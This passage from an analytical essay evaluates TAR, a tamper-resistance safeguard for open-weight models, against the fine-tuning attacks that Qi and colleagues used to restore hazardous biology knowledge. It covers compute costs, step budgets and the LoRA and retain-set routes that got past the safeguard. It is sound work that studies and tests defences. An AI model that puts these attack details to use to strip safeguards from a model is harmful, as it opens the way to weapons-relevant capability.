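which reaches the lower range at around step 80, before the warmup has even finished. This assumes that the same total movement of the weights would be enough with different data and settings, which may be wrong. The experiment would be easy to run. One 500-step attempt should take about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, so even ten seeds would cost only as much as a single 5,000-step attack.

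### The attacker's budget in proportion

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token: two to make the prediction and four to compute the gradient. Meta trained Llama 3 on roughly 15 trillion tokens. For the version with eight billion weights, that gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

Qi and colleagues estimate that their 1,000-step attack with the longer warmup took 8.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. The rule of thumb gives a similar figure, about 7.9 × 10¹⁷, if the 64,000 passages average 256 tokens each, or about 16 million tokens in total. The developers set 256 tokens as the limit for two of their other biology datasets.

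| Budget | Operations | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | 0.6 millionths |
| 1,000 steps | 8.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 millionths |
| 5,000 steps | 4.4 × 10¹⁸ | 6 millionths |
| 1% of pretraining | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 10,000 millionths |

The first three rows assume batches of 64 and the same cost per step. An Nvidia H100 processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate, would need about 37 minutes for the 1,000-step attack. (In practice the attacker would split the job, since full-parameter fine-tuning needs more memory than one such processor has. Qi and colleagues used four.)

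The developers' two statements about the attacker's budget leave a wide range between them. They expect an attacker to run about 500 steps, and they exclude from the threat model one who uses a significant fraction of the pretraining compute. If 1% counts as significant, the second limit allows about 16,000 times the compute of a 500-step attack. An attacker could stay below it and still try more than 8,000 attacks of 1,000 steps each, with different seeds, schedules and data, and keep the best model. The difference between the August budget and the revised one is much smaller, a factor of between two and ten.

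The developers compare the cost of an attack with the cost of pretraining because an attacker with enough compute to pretrain a model doesn't need the protected one. A lower threshold would also be sensible, since few people could spend even a thousandth of that amount, and a safeguard might still stop the rest if removing it cost more than they could afford. A few dollars' worth of processor time is unlikely to be too much for anyone seriously trying to build a weapon.

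### The case for narrower claims

Qi and colleagues, who do not ask for an unbreakable safeguard, compare the problem to rating safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert who attacks it with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The expert would get in eventually, or sooner with better tools, but the rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time, so a buyer can decide whether that is enough.

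In the same way, they argue, a developer should either test a defense thoroughly against everything its threat model allows or narrow the threat model to what the defense can reliably withstand. A narrow claim can still be worth making, because a safeguard that survives ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning would prevent accidents even if it stopped no determined attacker. For TAR, such a rating might state that full-parameter fine-tuning with AdamW, at a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and on no more than 32,000 passages, leaves the model below 35% on WMDP-Bio in at least 95% of runs. This example is hypothetical and may not be true of TAR, but anyone could test it.

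The comparison with safes is persuasive about how to state a claim, but less helpful for deciding whether the claim is worth anything. Fifteen minutes matters to a burglar because an alarm may have gone off and a guard may be coming. Someone fine-tuning a downloaded model faces no such threat at step 501 and can start again from an untouched copy after every failure. Once one person succeeds and publishes the weights, anyone can use the modified model. A time limit is more useful to a buyer judging security when it is based on the attacker's circumstances than when it is based on the point where the product starts to fail.

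The revised budget is of the second kind, because the developers moved to 500 steps after finding that TAR behaved consistently up to about that point. Attackers' resources and patience had not declined since August. By the critics' standard this was the right correction, because the new claim was closer to what the tests supported. But the developers still present 500 steps as an example of a reasonable limit on the adversary, without giving evidence about real adversaries. A claim narrowed until it is true may not help anyone decide whether to release a model, and Qi and colleagues say little about how to avoid this.

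### The case for raising the attacker's costs

The developers can reply that no safeguard of this kind will ever be perfect and that making attacks harder is still progress. Their tests partly support them. Their attack on the unlearning method LLMU needed fewer than 20 steps, while TAR usually withstood about 500. Qi and colleagues concede in a footnote that a defense may make attacks harder on average, and be valuable in some way, without improving security in the worst case. They set that possibility aside, so their results do not contradict the developers on this point.

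The size of the increase depends on where it starts. At the rate assumed above, 20 steps take about 45 seconds of processor time and 500 take about 18 minutes, which is a large relative increase but still little compute. An attacker who started with LoRA, as many people with limited hardware would, needed little or no extra compute in August 2024. The developers' appendix also accurately refers to the adversary's *initial* costs. Finding an attack that works may take skill, and diagnosing the early instability in TAR's training did, but after Qi and colleagues published the schedule, everyone else only had to copy it.

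Making attacks take more effort could still be worthwhile if later methods increased that effort much further. This is the best argument for treating TAR as research instead of as a product. Going from 20 steps to 500 gives some reason to think that another method could reach 50,000, and the developers' experiments with longer simulated attacks point in that direction. But the argument depends on future research, and it requires measuring the easiest successful attack, because an average over a fixed list of attacks can keep rising even if the easiest one gets no harder.

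A second reply is that developers can patch the gaps, as TAR's developers did for attacks that mix retain-set and forget-set text. They expected future work to fix the remaining weaknesses in the same way. They had known about the LoRA weakness since August, but when they retrained the biosecurity model in October, all six of its simulated attackers still used full-parameter fine-tuning. They added attacks with retain-set text alone to the cybersecurity model's training, which increased its simulated attackers from four to six. They did not add these attacks to the biosecurity model's training, and the critics later broke that model with retain-set text.

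The developers may have had good reasons, such as limited compute. A LoRA patch might well work, but nobody has shown that it does, or that it would preserve resistance to the other attacks. Attackers can also keep using the old release after a patched one comes out, so each patch protects only future models, and only if the developer finds the weakness before release.

The third reply, that tamper-resistance only supplements other measures, is true and was in the paper from the start. However, few other measures remain for an open-weight model, since the filters and monitoring of a closed service do not carry over. A company that relies on a safeguard in the weights would have almost no other protection unless it had also kept the dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data or held back its most capable models.

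The argument is stronger for closed models. Qi and colleagues point out that durable safeguards could also protect these if the weights are stolen or if a company lets customers fine-tune a model through its own service. Theft puts the attacker in the same position as someone who has downloaded an open model. In a fine-tuning service, however, the company sets the number of steps, the learning rate and schedule, and whether to use LoRA, and it can notice a customer who keeps trying. It could therefore enforce a limit of 500 steps, and the attacker could not easily change the conditions under which TAR works best. None of the tests of TAR used such a service, but it would fit the revised threat model much better than the open release for which the developers designed the method.
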